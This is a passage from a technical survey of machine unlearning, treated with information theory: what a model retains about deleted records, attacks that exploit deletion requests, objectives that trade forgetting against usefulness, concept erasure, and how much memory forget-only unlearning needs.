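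Proving that an attack worked is similarly difficult, because for any text, some program can print it without using the model. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues therefore argue that a short attacking program is convincing only if no equally short program could print the text without the model. Achille and colleagues instead measure the coding length of the weights, but their answer again depends on an arbitrary choice, because the analyst must pick a code before seeing the data.

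Rate-distortion theory also has a version for individual objects. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* defines the rate of a string x at distortion D as the length of the shortest program that outputs an object within distance D of x. Averaged over strings from a well-behaved random source, the curve of rate against distortion is close to Shannon's, but the curve for one string can look very different. If a thousand yes/no answers are all "yes", a very short program reproduces them perfectly. An attacker limited to 100 bits makes at least about 316 mistakes on average over random lists of a thousand answers, but may make none on this list. De Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* uses ordinary compression methods to approximate the curves for individual files.

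### Whether a record was used, and what it contained

An attacker may want to know whether a record was in the training data, or what the record contained. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, isolate the question of membership. They start with n pairs of records and toss a coin for each pair to decide which record goes into the training data. They then measure how much the trained model reveals about the coin tosses to someone who has all 2n records. This is at most one bit per training record, however long the records are. Information about content has no such limit. If a record is a measurement with unlimited decimal places, revealing it exactly reveals infinitely many bits.

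Each random sequence that Morris and colleagues used has 704 bits of content, but its membership (whether it was in the training data) is at most one bit. Suppose an unlearning procedure leaves a sequence fully readable in one run out of ten and removes it completely in the others. On average, it reveals 0.1 bits about membership and 70 bits about content. A strict-looking limit on membership information can therefore allow a large leak of content.

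Either kind of information can survive without the other. In some of their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues identified training passages with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but could not extract any of them. Liu and colleagues retrained models that still completed passages the researchers had deleted from the training data.

Knowing that a patient is in an HIV clinic's dataset is enough to reveal the diagnosis, but a developer who wants to remove a weapon recipe cares only whether the model retains the recipe's content.

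### Attackers who kept the old model

Suppose the model is the sum of everyone's salaries. After Alice asks the company to delete her data, it publishes the sum of the other salaries, which is what retraining would give. Even someone who knows all the other salaries learns nothing about hers from the new sum. But anyone who kept the old sum can subtract the new one and get her salary exactly.

For an attacker who has both models, the quantity to limit is I(W,W';F|R). No unlearning procedure can bring it below I(W;F|R), because the attacker already has the original model.

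*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this attack in which each output looks harmless. The algorithm first publishes a random string of bits, z. When someone asks to delete a record x, the algorithm flips the bits of z wherever x has a 1 and publishes the result. Each output is uniformly random on its own, but the two together reveal x.

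The paper's main result is about people who never asked for deletion. For example, a company might publish the exact median salary of an odd number of people. If Alice earns more than the median and withdraws her record, the published figure moves down to the next person's salary, which Alice then learns.

An exact median was never private, so they also construct a task that a company can perform once with differential privacy. They prove that perfect retraining on this task lets an attacker rebuild almost the entire dataset by issuing deletion requests:

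1. The attacker plants dummy records in the dataset.
2. The company has to publish approximate answers to a batch of counting questions about the real records, such as how many fall into a given group. The number of dummies determines which batch.
3. The attacker deletes some dummies, and retraining produces answers to the next batch.
4. One batch has enough noise to protect the real records. After collecting all the batches, the attacker can combine the answers with a known method and recover nearly every record.

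The number of dummies has to grow with the size of the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as the attacker likes. The proof shows that perfect forgetting of F can expose R. The task is artificial, though, so the proof doesn't show that deletions from a language model leak this way.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the remaining records. An observer must be able to simulate every later release from the original release and the deleted records alone. If the simulation is exact, then

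I(W'₁,…,W'ₖ;R|W,F) = 0,

where W'₁ to W'ₖ are the models released after each of k deletions. The sum of salaries passes this test even though it exposes Alice, because anyone who knows the first sum and her salary can calculate the second. The median fails.

### What the system still stores

The *system-aware* definition of Lu and colleagues covers the model and everything else the system keeps after a deletion, such as stored records and statistics. Together, these must have nearly the same distribution as if the system had trained on S' minus F, where S' is a subset of the original data that may depend on that data but not on who later asks for deletion.

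Suppose a developer trains on a random sample of 1,000 records and discards the rest. When ten people in the sample ask for deletion, the developer retrains on the remaining 990. This satisfies the system-aware definition, with the first sample as S', but not the usual definition, because retraining from scratch would have drawn a new sample of 1,000. If someone outside the sample asks for deletion, the developer doesn't have to do anything. Lu and colleagues prove that the part of S' left after deletion reveals no more about F than the whole retain set does.

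The system-aware definition also counts information stored outside the model. If a company retrains its model perfectly but leaves the deleted records in a cache, I(W';F|R) is zero, although an intruder could read every record. If M is everything the system stores besides the model, I(W',M;F|R) would include the information in the cache.

### Who decides what F contains

All these definitions take F as given. But a songwriter who asks a company to stop its model from reproducing a song usually cannot list the training documents that contain the lyrics. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn such a request into a forget set. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books.

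Text from *Never Gonna Give You Up* appears in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. The lyrics also turned up in a Python file and a sandwich review. Some overlapping text is older than the song. About a fifth of *Red Terror*, by The Weeknd, matched text in a corpus compiled before the song came out, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910.

The researchers tested requests to suppress 50 works at a time. They counted the 100-character passages that a model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing exactly. In one comparison, they built forget sets with a standard text search, gave the same sets to different unlearning algorithms, and averaged the results over three models. SimNPO removed 10.5% of these passages from the requested works, and UNDIAL removed 98.2%. But UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of these passages from works that nobody had asked to suppress.

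Putting the test passages themselves into F did not solve the problem. With this change, SimNPO removed 99.4% of the requested passages across six models, but it also removed 86.3% of the others, and scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

Text search can also miss documents that contain the same information in altered form. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on copies of a short text with about half the tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the original text word for word.

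A narrow choice of F makes forgetting look easy. If F contains only the official lyrics page and R keeps all the other copies, I(W;F|R) is close to zero before any unlearning has taken place. To see the general rule, divide a forget set into F₁ and F₂. The information about both parts splits as

I(W';F₁,F₂|R) = I(W';F₂|R) + I(W';F₁|R,F₂).

If the developer moves F₂ into the retain set, only the last term still counts as surviving information. A developer can therefore reduce the reported number of surviving bits by leaving documents out of F, without changing any weights.

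## How has forgetting been written as a trade-off between information and usefulness?

Setting every weight to zero removes all information about the forget set F, along with everything else the model learned. A developer who wants a usable model has to limit both the information that remains about F and the usefulness that the model loses. Rate-distortion theory handles this kind of trade-off. In the publisher's version of the theory, the rate is the information kept about what must be removed, and the distortion is the loss of usefulness.

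### The information bottleneck

Ordinary rate-distortion theory needs someone to choose an error measure. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek removed that choice in *The Information Bottleneck Method* (2000) by naming a target instead. Let X be a photograph of a handwritten digit and Y the digit it shows. The method looks for a compressed representation Z of the photograph that minimises

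β·I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits Z keeps about the photograph, and the second is the number it keeps about the digit. The number β sets the weight of one term relative to the other. The distortion is the information about the digit lost in compression, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y). When the penalty on bits about the photograph is high, Z drops the slant and thickness of the strokes and keeps little more than the digit.

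Neither term is easy to compute in a neural network, so researchers replace both with limits. For the first, they add noise to the representation and compare it with a fixed reference distribution q:

I(X;Z) ≤ average of D(Z given X ‖ q).

This is an upper limit for any q, although a poor choice of q makes it loose. For the second term, the average log loss of a predictor trained to guess Y from Z gives a lower limit, I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − log loss. A lower limit suits ordinary training, which is meant to raise I(Z;Y). An unlearning method meant to reduce the information about forgotten labels needs an upper limit, because reducing a lower limit doesn't guarantee that the information itself falls.

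The bottleneck also has no forget set. It compresses all inputs the same way, so anyone applying it to unlearning has to decide which information to penalize.

### Paying for forgetting with noise

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto charge for the difference from retraining. Their *forgetting Lagrangian* adds two costs:

average loss of W' on R + λ·D(W' given F and R ‖ V given R),

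where V is the retrained model, possibly with some noise added to its weights. On average, this divergence is at least the surviving information I(W';F|R), so keeping it small limits that too.

A model with one weight illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the weight is 3.0 after training on everything and 2.8 after retraining. Without noise, anyone who sees the weight can tell the two models apart, and the divergence is infinite. If the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both weights, the divergence becomes 0.2²/(2σ²) nats. That is 0.5 nats at σ = 0.2 and 0.02 nats at σ = 1, where the two models are almost indistinguishable.

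The noise also makes the model worse. If the loss on R rises as ½h(w − 2.8)² around its lowest point, the noise adds ½hσ² to it on average. Adding the two costs and minimising over σ gives

σ² = 0.2·√(λ/h).

The best noise is therefore large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep. Golatkar and colleagues apply the same rule to whole networks, estimating the steepness for each weight. The calculation is exact if the loss is quadratic and the developer knows how far retraining would have moved the weight. In a deep network, the quadratic loss and the retraining distance are both approximations, so the limit on surviving information is only as accurate as they are.

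The Lagrangian also has a reading in PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits how much better a model can do on its training data than on new data. The limit depends on the divergence from a "prior", a distribution over models fixed without looking at that data. V can serve as the prior for F because it does not depend on F. Suppose F consists of m records drawn independently from the same source as the new data, and losses lie between 0 and 1. Then, with 95% confidence,

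average loss on new data ≤ average loss on F + √((D + ln(40√m))/(2m)),

where D is the divergence in the Lagrangian. With 200 records and D = 20 nats, W' can do better on F than on new data by at most 0.26. With D = 0 the limit is still 0.13, because 200 records are a small sample. A low divergence thus stops the model from treating F as familiar.

### One formula for attributes and records

Xu and Strohmer use a more general objective. They minimise

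(1 − λ)·C + λ·I(Ŷ;U),

where Ŷ is the model's output, U is whatever it should not reveal, and C is the loss of usefulness. Classical rate-distortion theory is the case in which U is the entire source X, the output is a reconstruction X̂, and C is the average distortion. After rescaling λ, the objective is then the average of d(X,X̂) plus λ·I(X;X̂). Each λ picks out the point on the curve R(D) where the slope is −1/λ, provided the outputs may be random.

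In *feature unlearning*, U is an attribute such as sex. Xu and Strohmer give the example of a recruiting model that favoured men. Removing explicit gender markers did not fix this, because features such as attendance at a women's college still indicated gender. If I(Ŷ;U) is zero, nobody can infer the attribute from the output alone, and if it is small, Fano's inequality limits how often they can guess it correctly.

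They measure usefulness separately within each group because overall accuracy would partly reward the leak that the second term penalises. If employers used to prefer men, an output that reveals sex predicts past hiring better than one that hides it.

Xu and Strohmer find an exact solution for perfect independence, under some smoothness assumptions. When the output is a single score, the solution replaces each applicant's score with an average of the scores at the same percentile among men and among women. The two groups then have identical distributions of scores, but anyone who knows an applicant's sex can reverse the averaging and recover the original score. Xu and Strohmer measure usefulness for a user who has both the new score and the applicant's sex, so by their measure the solution loses no usefulness.

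The exact solution is hard to compute in general. For photographs of faces, they trained a neural network to approximate it, but the proof of independence does not cover the approximation. They also tried simply penalising an estimate of I(Ŷ;U) on four standard datasets. This gave the best balance between accuracy and equal treatment on the income and reoffending data. On the other two datasets, it did slightly worse than a method based on averaging.

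### Guessing where an input came from

Deleting records needs a different U. In *marginal unlearning*, it is a hidden label that an auditor creates:

1. The auditor tosses a fair coin.
2. On heads, the auditor draws an example from the retained data. On tails, the example comes from a mixture in which a share α is forgotten data and the rest is retained data.
3. The model processes the example, and an observer who sees only the output tries to guess how the coin fell.

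The strict definition requires that no output change the odds of heads versus tails by more than a factor of e^ε. A looser definition requires only that the mutual information between the output and the coin, I(Ŷ;U), be at most μ.

Xu and Strohmer give several reasons for measuring only this marginal contribution. One is that an auditor can check it with the released model and the data. The usual definition compares W' with a retrained model that nobody has seen, and they argue that a dishonest developer could pass such a comparison without deleting anything.

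Their other reasons concern usefulness. If F contains fifty photographs of buses and R contains thousands, removing all information about the fifty would damage the model's ability to recognise buses. The marginal measure penalises only the information that F adds to R. It also gives the outputs on F a target. In one experiment, the retained numbers were spread evenly between −3 and 3, while the forgotten ones were clustered around zero. The marginal penalty spread the forgotten numbers out to match the retained ones. Two methods that only pushed the model away from F tended to move them towards the edges, which replaced the old pattern with a new one.

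A high-probability lemma converts μ into a limit on the observer's odds. If the coin's information is at most μ nats, then the share of outputs that keep the odds within a factor of e^ε is at least

1 − √(2μ)/tanh(ε/2).

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the average gap between the observer's probabilities for heads and tails to √(2μ). Markov's inequality then limits how often the gap far exceeds that average. Odds of e to 1, for instance, correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%, a gap of 0.462. Guaranteeing that 95% of outputs stay within those odds requires √(2μ) to be at most 0.05 × 0.462, so μ can be at most about 0.00027 nats. At 0.01 nats, the lemma guarantees this for only 69% of outputs.

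A small enough forget set meets the 0.00027-nat limit whatever the model does with it. Even if the model gives F outputs that never occur on R, the information about the coin is only about 0.35α nats, because most of the mixture is retained data. Any forget set smaller than about 0.08% of the data therefore passes. Its outputs fall within the 5% that the lemma leaves out. An auditor could avoid this by setting α to 1, which compares F with R directly, but Xu and Strohmer recommend an α that reflects the real sizes of the two sets. Their strict definition allows no exceptions, so it would catch such a model.

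### The link to retraining

Xu and Strohmer also prove a theorem that connects their measure to the usual standard. It compares the outputs of W' with those of the retrained model V, each pooled over the mixed data. The total variation between the two pools is at most

√½·(√a + √b) + √(2μ) + T.

Here a and b are the amounts by which the log losses of W' and V on retained data exceed the best possible. T is the total variation between V's outputs on retained data and on mixed data. When μ is 0.00027 nats, the middle term is 0.023. The first term is 0.14 even when a and b are only 0.01 nats each.

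Both T and b depend on the unseen retrained model, which the approach was meant to do without. An auditor can avoid computing T, because only a share α of the mixed data differs from the retained data, so T is at most α. But the same argument limits the distance bounded by the middle term to α as well, and it holds for every model, including the original W. If F is one record in 10,000, the two distances add up to at most 0.0002, whether or not any unlearning has taken place.

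The pooling causes a more serious problem. A classifier could output only a label, one of ten, and have memorised the label of every record in F and R, each drawn uniformly at random. It would then give each label a tenth of the time on both retained and forgotten records. The outputs would contain no information about the coin, so the original model would pass even the strict test, with ε = 0 and any α. Yet anyone who has a forgotten record's input could use the model to get its label, whereas a retrained model would be right one time in ten. The original model therefore reveals 3.3 bits per record, or about 3,300 bits for a thousand records.

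If the classifier outputs probabilities instead of labels alone, the test can favour the wrong model. W was trained on both sets and is confident on both. V may be confident on R but not on F, which it was not trained on, so its outputs reveal which set an input came from. Xu and Strohmer prove that a retrained model can fail the test only if its outputs change at or above a certain rate as the input changes. That rate can be tiny for a model with many outputs, so the proof does not rule out this case.

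The measure is more informative when F has distinctive outputs. In a test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Xu and Strohmer made a classifier forget 99.5% of the training images of the digit 3. The original classifier outputs "3" for nearly all of F and almost never for R, so the coin is much easier to guess. The marginal penalty brought the classifier's accuracy on F closer to that of a retrained model than two competing methods did, and was less sensitive to λ.

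However, they penalised a stand-in for I(Ŷ;U) that compares only the average probabilities given to each digit. By the data-processing inequality, the stand-in cannot exceed the information in the full outputs, so it can be low even when that information is high. They also allowed a run to stop once the stand-in had dropped by 15%. With about a tenth of the data in F, the stand-in starts near 0.037 nats, and a 15% cut leaves about 0.031, more than a hundred times the 0.00027 that the lemma requires for its 95% figure.

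### Compressing what the network sees

Other methods apply the bottleneck to a network's internal representations. *CRFU* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning. Its method, compressive representation forgetting, takes a model trained with an information bottleneck and trains it further to reduce the information that the representation Z contains about the forgotten inputs and their labels. Two other terms in the training objective keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

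Only the term for the inputs is an upper limit on information, obtained with a Gaussian reference distribution. For the labels, the method lowers the predictor's log-probability of the correct answer. This gives only a lower limit on information, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the information itself falls.

Wang and colleagues also argue that minimising their loss is equivalent to retraining with a bottleneck on R. They prove that the combined loss is at least as large as the retraining loss, but minimising an upper bound does not necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. They also assume in the proof that information about the retained inputs and information about the forgotten inputs add up.

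On MNIST, they report that the method improved the defence against a reconstruction attack by about 200% and lowered accuracy by 1.5%. They measured the defence by the attacker's mean squared error, which is distortion in the first sense. They measured it for only one attack, so the result does not give a lower bound on the error of other attackers.

A more basic difficulty is that the network computes Z from whatever input it is shown. Even a model retrained without a photograph will, when shown that photograph, produce a representation that contains information about it. Zero information is therefore the wrong target if retraining is the standard. The measure also does not limit what the weights reveal to someone who does not have the photograph.

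Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Information Bottleneck*, do measure information in the weights θ. Their objective is

β·I(retained inputs; θ) − I(retained labels; θ).

F does not appear in it. They derive an upper limit on the first term, but this limits how much information the weights contain about R. The first term would be zero for weights that stored F in full and nothing about the retained inputs. Any forgetting has to come from the update they use in practice, which estimates the effect of the unwanted data with influence functions and then adds a regulariser.

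In one experiment, Han and colleagues tried to make a classifier forget misleading colours they had added to handwritten digits. The best version of their method scored 94.4% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 97.9% for retraining. A membership attack scored 4.3% on their model and 21.3% on the retrained one. They count a lower attack score as better, but if the aim is to match retraining, a large gap in either direction is a failure.

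Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, leave the network's weights unchanged. They insert a small transformation, often a single linear map, just before the final layer. They train it with one penalty that keeps the representations of retained images where they were and another that pulls the representations of forgotten images towards the average of the whole dataset.

Both penalties come from upper bounds on mutual information. The derivation assumes that every representation has Gaussian noise added to it, but training never adds any. Without noise, a map could shrink the differences between forgotten images to a thousandth of their size, and an attacker could recover them by multiplying by a thousand.

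The limit on forgotten information is also too loose to certify forgetting. It equals half the average squared distance from a transformed representation to the representations in the dataset. It is smallest when the transformed representation equals the dataset's average, where it is half the total variance. For a representation with 512 coordinates, each with variance 1, the limit is therefore at least 256 nats, or about 369 bits, per image. Almudévar and Ortega minimise it as a loss and do not report it as a guarantee.

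The method works well for removing whole classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut accuracy on the forgotten classes from 71.2% to 0.2%. Accuracy on the other classes was 73.4%, compared with 74.4% for retraining. On a larger collection, the method was 233 times as fast as retraining, and a version that needs no retained data was 757 times as fast.

The results for individual images are weaker. After the researchers applied unlearning to a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, a membership attack was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% on the original model and 54.2% on a retrained one.

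Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the unchanged network still encodes the forget set, and that their method protects only against people who cannot see inside the network. Anyone who has downloaded the model can remove the extra layer, just as they could remove a filter on replies. They suggest training the whole network with the same losses to remove the information from the weights as well, which would take much more computation.

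### Erasing a concept

A related line of work removes a concept, such as sex, from the vectors that represent words or documents. It borrows a formula from rate-distortion theory, the *coding rate*, which estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a fixed precision. For vectors with a single coordinate, the coding rate is

½ log₂(1 + m/ε²),

where m is the average of the squared coordinates and ε² is the allowed squared error. With more coordinates, the formula uses the averages of all their squares and products. The distortion here is a fixed setting, neither an attacker's error nor a loss of usefulness.

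*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) introduced FaRM, which raises the coding rate within each group so that its members have less in common and the group is harder to recognise. When there is no particular task to preserve, FaRM also tries to keep the overall rate at a set value so that other information survives. KRaM, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), replaces the groups with a measure of how similar two concept labels are, so it can handle concepts that vary continuously, such as age.

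A perfect score can leave the concept fully readable, because a coding rate is not mutual information. With the overall rate fixed, the average rate within groups is highest when all groups have the same average squares and products of coordinates. Suppose a coordinate is always 1 or −1 for men, and for women is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 otherwise. The average square is 1 in both groups, so the objective is at its maximum, yet the coordinate's value always reveals the sex. These methods optimise the coding rate, so other researchers have to test whether the concept is gone.

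Xu and Strohmer note that LEACE, another erasure method, is guaranteed to block every linear probe, but that nonlinear probes may still find the concept.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much a representation can keep if it must reveal nothing at all about a concept. Let X be the original vector, U the concept and Z the erased vector, with I(Z;U) = 0. Then

I(Z;X) ≤ I(Z;X,U) = I(Z;U) + I(Z;X|U) = I(Z;X|U) ≤ H(X|U).

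Perfect erasure of a concept can therefore preserve at most the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. Suppose X records an author's sex and whether the author has a traditionally male first name. If half the authors are men, and 90% of men and 10% of women have such a name, X contains 1.47 bits, and perfectly erasing sex leaves at most 0.47 bits.

A representation that records only whether the name and the sex agree reaches this limit. On its own, it reveals nothing about either fact, so it is useless for predicting the kind of name. But someone who already knows the author's sex can work out the kind of name from it exactly.

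## How much must a model remember in order to forget on request?

Gradient ascent needs only the original model W and the forget set F, so a developer can use it even after discarding the retain set R. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (October 2026), Radić, Singhal and Sanyal call unlearning from W and F alone *forget-only* unlearning. They prove that it cannot reliably match retraining for several standard learning methods, because ordinary training discards information that a later deletion needs.

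### The same model from different data

Suppose a clinic trains a model that returns the lowest dose of a drug at which any patient responded. In one dataset, patients responded at 10, 12 and 30 mg. In another, they responded at 10, 25 and 30 mg. The model returns 10 mg for both datasets. If the patient who responded at 10 mg asks for their record to be deleted, retraining gives 12 mg for the first dataset and 25 mg for the second. A forget-only procedure receives the same model and the same deleted record in both cases, so it cannot determine which answer is right.

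A median has the same problem. The lists −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have a median of 0, but deleting two zeros from each changes the medians to −10 and 10. Radić and colleagues also construct an example for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. Two datasets in the plane give the same dividing line, but deleting one shared point from both and retraining gives lines at right angles to each other.

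The problem arises for any learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors from a finite list. Suppose three examples are enough to single out any rule on the list, and the training set contains four copies each of three examples for which only rule A fits all three, plus three examples that single out rule B. Rule A gets at most three examples wrong and every other rule gets at least four wrong, so training returns A. It would also return A if the last three examples singled out rule C instead. After the twelve copied examples are deleted, retraining returns B in the first case and C in the second. This request is unusual because F is four times as large as R, but the support vector machine fails after a single deletion.

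### One output for many targets

Radić and colleagues compare an unlearning procedure's output with a retrained model that has been put through the same procedure with a request to delete nothing. A procedure that always returns the same fixed model would match this standard perfectly. They rule this out with a usefulness condition, which requires that a procedure asked to delete nothing return a model close to the one it was given, except with some small probability u.

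Now suppose that k datasets all produce the same W, and that deleting the same F should lead to k widely separated retrained models. With the differential-privacy inequality and δ = 0, the proof has four steps:

1. Draw a region around each retrained model, small enough that no two regions overlap. By the usefulness condition, the standard of comparison for each dataset falls in its own region with probability at least 1 − u.
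2. The procedure receives the same W and F in all k cases, so it has a single output distribution.
3. To satisfy the inequality for every dataset, this distribution must give each region a probability of at least e^(−ε)·(1 − u).
4. The k probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so ε ≥ ln k + ln(1 − u).

With 1,024 datasets and u = 0.1, ε must be at least 6.8. The inequality then allows some outcomes to be over 900 times more likely under unlearning than under retraining, or the reverse.

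Two datasets are enough to force a lower bound on ε. The output must miss one of the two regions at least half the time, but under the inequality it can miss either region with probability at most e^ε·u. Hence ε ≥ ln(1/(2u)), which is 6.2 when u = 0.001. A procedure that preserves a model more faithfully when there is nothing to delete must therefore have a weaker guarantee. For the support vector machine, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no fixed amount of added noise gives a finite ε that holds for every dataset.

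Radić and colleagues prove the theorem for Rényi divergence, a related measure of the distance between distributions. Using this measure changes only some exponents in the argument. The theorem does not apply to a learner that stores its whole dataset in the model, because then no two datasets produce the same model.

### Counting the bits

How much would a model have to store to make forget-only unlearning possible? Let S be the whole training dataset, drawn from a stated distribution. Let F₁, …, F_K be deletion requests that might arrive, and let V₁, …, V_K be the corresponding retrained models. Nobody knows in advance which request will come, so W must contain enough information to produce any of them. Radić and colleagues prove that

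I(W;S) ≥ Σ [H(Vᵢ | V₁, …, Vᵢ₋₁, F₁, …, Fᵢ) − h(β) − β·log(q − 1)].

The entropy term counts only the information that Vᵢ adds to the earlier requests and retrained models, since several deletions may expose the same information. β is an upper limit on the probability that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one, and q is the number of values that Vᵢ could still take. The proof splits the information in W among the requests and applies the data-processing inequality to each. Fano's inequality then gives the last two terms, which together limit how much uncertainty about Vᵢ can remain given an unlearned model with error rate β.

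Suppose the lowest-dose learner has 204,800 possible doses, divided into 200 blocks of 1,024. Each block contains one patient, at a dose chosen at random. The first 99 patients did not respond, and the other 101 did. The model is the dose of patient 100, which contains 10 bits of information about the dataset.

If patient 100 asks for deletion, the new model is the dose of patient 101. If patients 100 and 101 both ask, it is the dose of patient 102, and so on up to patient 200. To support deletion requests covering up to 100 people, the procedure must therefore be able to produce 100 further doses, each with 10 bits of new information. With perfect recovery, W must contain at least 1,000 bits, 100 times as many as ordinary training keeps. If the procedure may give the wrong model 10% of the time, the minimum falls to 853 bits, and at an error rate of 50% it is still 400 bits.

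The choice of one dose out of 204,800 can carry at most 17.6 bits, so choosing a better dose cannot solve the problem. The developer also has to store something else.

Whatever the developer stores also makes the data easy to extract. Someone who copies the model and its extra storage can run the unlearning procedure privately. A request to forget patient 100's dose returns patient 101's, a request to forget both returns patient 102's, and 100 such requests recover 100 patients' exact doses.

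In ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear model, a system can need stored information about the dataset to carry out a deletion even when the model itself contains none. When each input is a category and each label is +1 or −1, the fitted coefficient for a category is the sum of its labels divided by the number of its examples plus a constant λ. Suppose each of 100 categories has one, two or three positive examples, chosen at random, and equally many negative ones. The labels cancel, so every coefficient is zero and the model contains no information about the dataset. If one positive example is then deleted, with λ = 1, the correct coefficient for its category becomes −1/2, −1/4 or −1/6, depending on whether the category started with one, two or three positive examples. Since the request could concern any category, the system must store all 100 counts, which takes about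 158 bits.

### The learning rule matters

The lowest-dose rule needs 1,000 bits, but other ways of finding a threshold need far fewer. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that finds a threshold by binary search. It tries the middle of the range, moves left or right depending on which examples the threshold gets wrong, and stops at the first threshold with no errors. It stores the result and the number of errors at each threshold it tried.

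When someone asks for deletion, the procedure subtracts the errors that their examples caused. The first threshold on the search path with no remaining errors is the one retraining would have chosen. For 200 examples and 204,800 positions, the learner needs about 160 bits of storage, and it handles any number of deletions exactly. It requires that some threshold fits all the original examples.

If the original data may contain contradictions, the storage needed can grow in proportion to the dataset. In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) consider a system that can store any information in advance. After any deletion, it only has to answer whether some rule in a given class fits all the remaining examples.

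Forgetting on request can require a lot of memory even for a threshold rule, which answers "no" to the left of some point and "yes" from there on. Suppose there is a "no" example at every position from 1 to n, and a "yes" example at each position in a secret subset. To learn whether there is a "yes" at position 1, we delete every "no" except the one at position 1. The remaining examples fit a threshold rule only if position 1 lacks a "yes". For position 2, we keep only the "no" at position 2, and also delete the "yes" at position 1 if there was one. Continuing in this way reveals the whole subset. The stored information must be enough to answer all n of these possible requests, so it must contain at least n bits.

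Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. The minimum storage is proportional to the number of examples or to the *eluder dimension* of the class, whichever is smaller. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of labelled examples in which the earlier examples never determine the label of the next. They also show that a class can have a small VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard it is to learn, and still require storage proportional to the size of the dataset.

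Limiting the number of deletions can greatly reduce how much the system must store. If at most one example will ever be deleted, and no rule fits the original data, the system only has to store the examples whose individual removal would let some rule fit the rest. For flat boundaries in d dimensions, there are at most d + 2 such examples, however large the dataset. But the storage needed grows exponentially with the number of deletions allowed.

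### Giving the records to the users

Ghazi and colleagues reduce the company's storage by giving each person a *ticket* to hand back with a deletion request. For the lowest-dose learner, if all the doses are different, patient 100's ticket contains patient 101's dose, patient 101's ticket contains patient 102's, and so on. The company stores only the current model. If patients 100 to 104 all ask for deletion, the company can follow their tickets to patient 105's dose.

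For other learners, the tickets contain summaries of groups of records. With eight records, the fifth person's ticket contains separate summaries of records 1 to 4, record 6, and records 7 and 8. If only the fifth person leaves, the procedure merges these into one summary of the seven remaining records. This works for any class of rules in which two groups' summaries can be merged exactly, and the tickets grow only with the logarithm of the number of records.

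Tickets can greatly reduce central storage. In the yes/no problem with thresholds, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that one bit is enough if people hold tickets, whereas without tickets the storage must grow in proportion to the size of the dataset.

However, the information has moved to the users. Patient 100's ticket contains patient 101's dose, and will still contain it if patient 101 later asks for deletion. Ghazi and colleagues suggest encrypting the tickets, which would stop patient 100 from reading the dose. But their definition of unlearning only requires the new model to match a retrained one, so it doesn't limit what someone could learn from the tickets or the company's remaining storage.

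### What an auditor would have to check

Suppose a clinic uses the lowest-dose learner and keeps a sorted list of doses to handle deletions. When patient 101 asks for deletion, the published model does not change, because it is still patient 100's dose. But if the clinic fails to remove patient 101 from the list, all 10 bits about that patient remain in its storage.

An auditor who examines only the published model cannot distinguish this clinic from one that deleted the entry. The auditor also needs access to everything else the system stores, including backups and outstanding tickets.

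Practical unlearning methods can store a great deal. The method in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) keeps the intermediate models and a table of which records each training step used. Any intermediate model saved after the deleted record was used may contain information about that record, so the operator has to replace it as well as the final model.

This kind of storage need not reveal the deleted data. In the binary-search scheme, subtracting the deleted examples' errors leaves exactly the counts that retraining would have produced. If the operator also destroys the old counts, no information about F remains beyond what R reveals. The storage still contains information about the people in R, because the system must be able to handle their deletion requests too.

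### Limits of the result

The bounds apply to systems that must handle every permitted request, including the worst ones. Random requests can require much less storage. Suppose ten of the 200 patients, chosen at random, ask for deletion. If the clinic stores the four lowest doses that worked, which takes 40 bits, it can give the exact retrained model unless all four of those patients are among the ten. The chance of that is about three in a million.

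Radić and colleagues stress that their results do not rule out forget-only unlearning in general. It can work if the deletion barely changes the model, if synthetic data can stand in for R, or if the developer has a weaker goal than matching a retrained model. Many language-model methods have only a weaker goal. They are meant to stop a model from producing certain text, and the bounds do not show that this requires extra memory.

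So far, researchers have calculated the bounds only for simple learners. Large neural networks already memorise some of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning procedure could use this memorisation.

Srivastava (2025), in *The Fundamental Limits of LLM Unlearning*, derived a minimum running time for approximate unlearning in language models from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. That bound is no longer supported, because OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). The refutation does not affect the memory bounds, which concern bits rather than computing time.

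## Which unlearning procedures come with a proven limit on surviving information?
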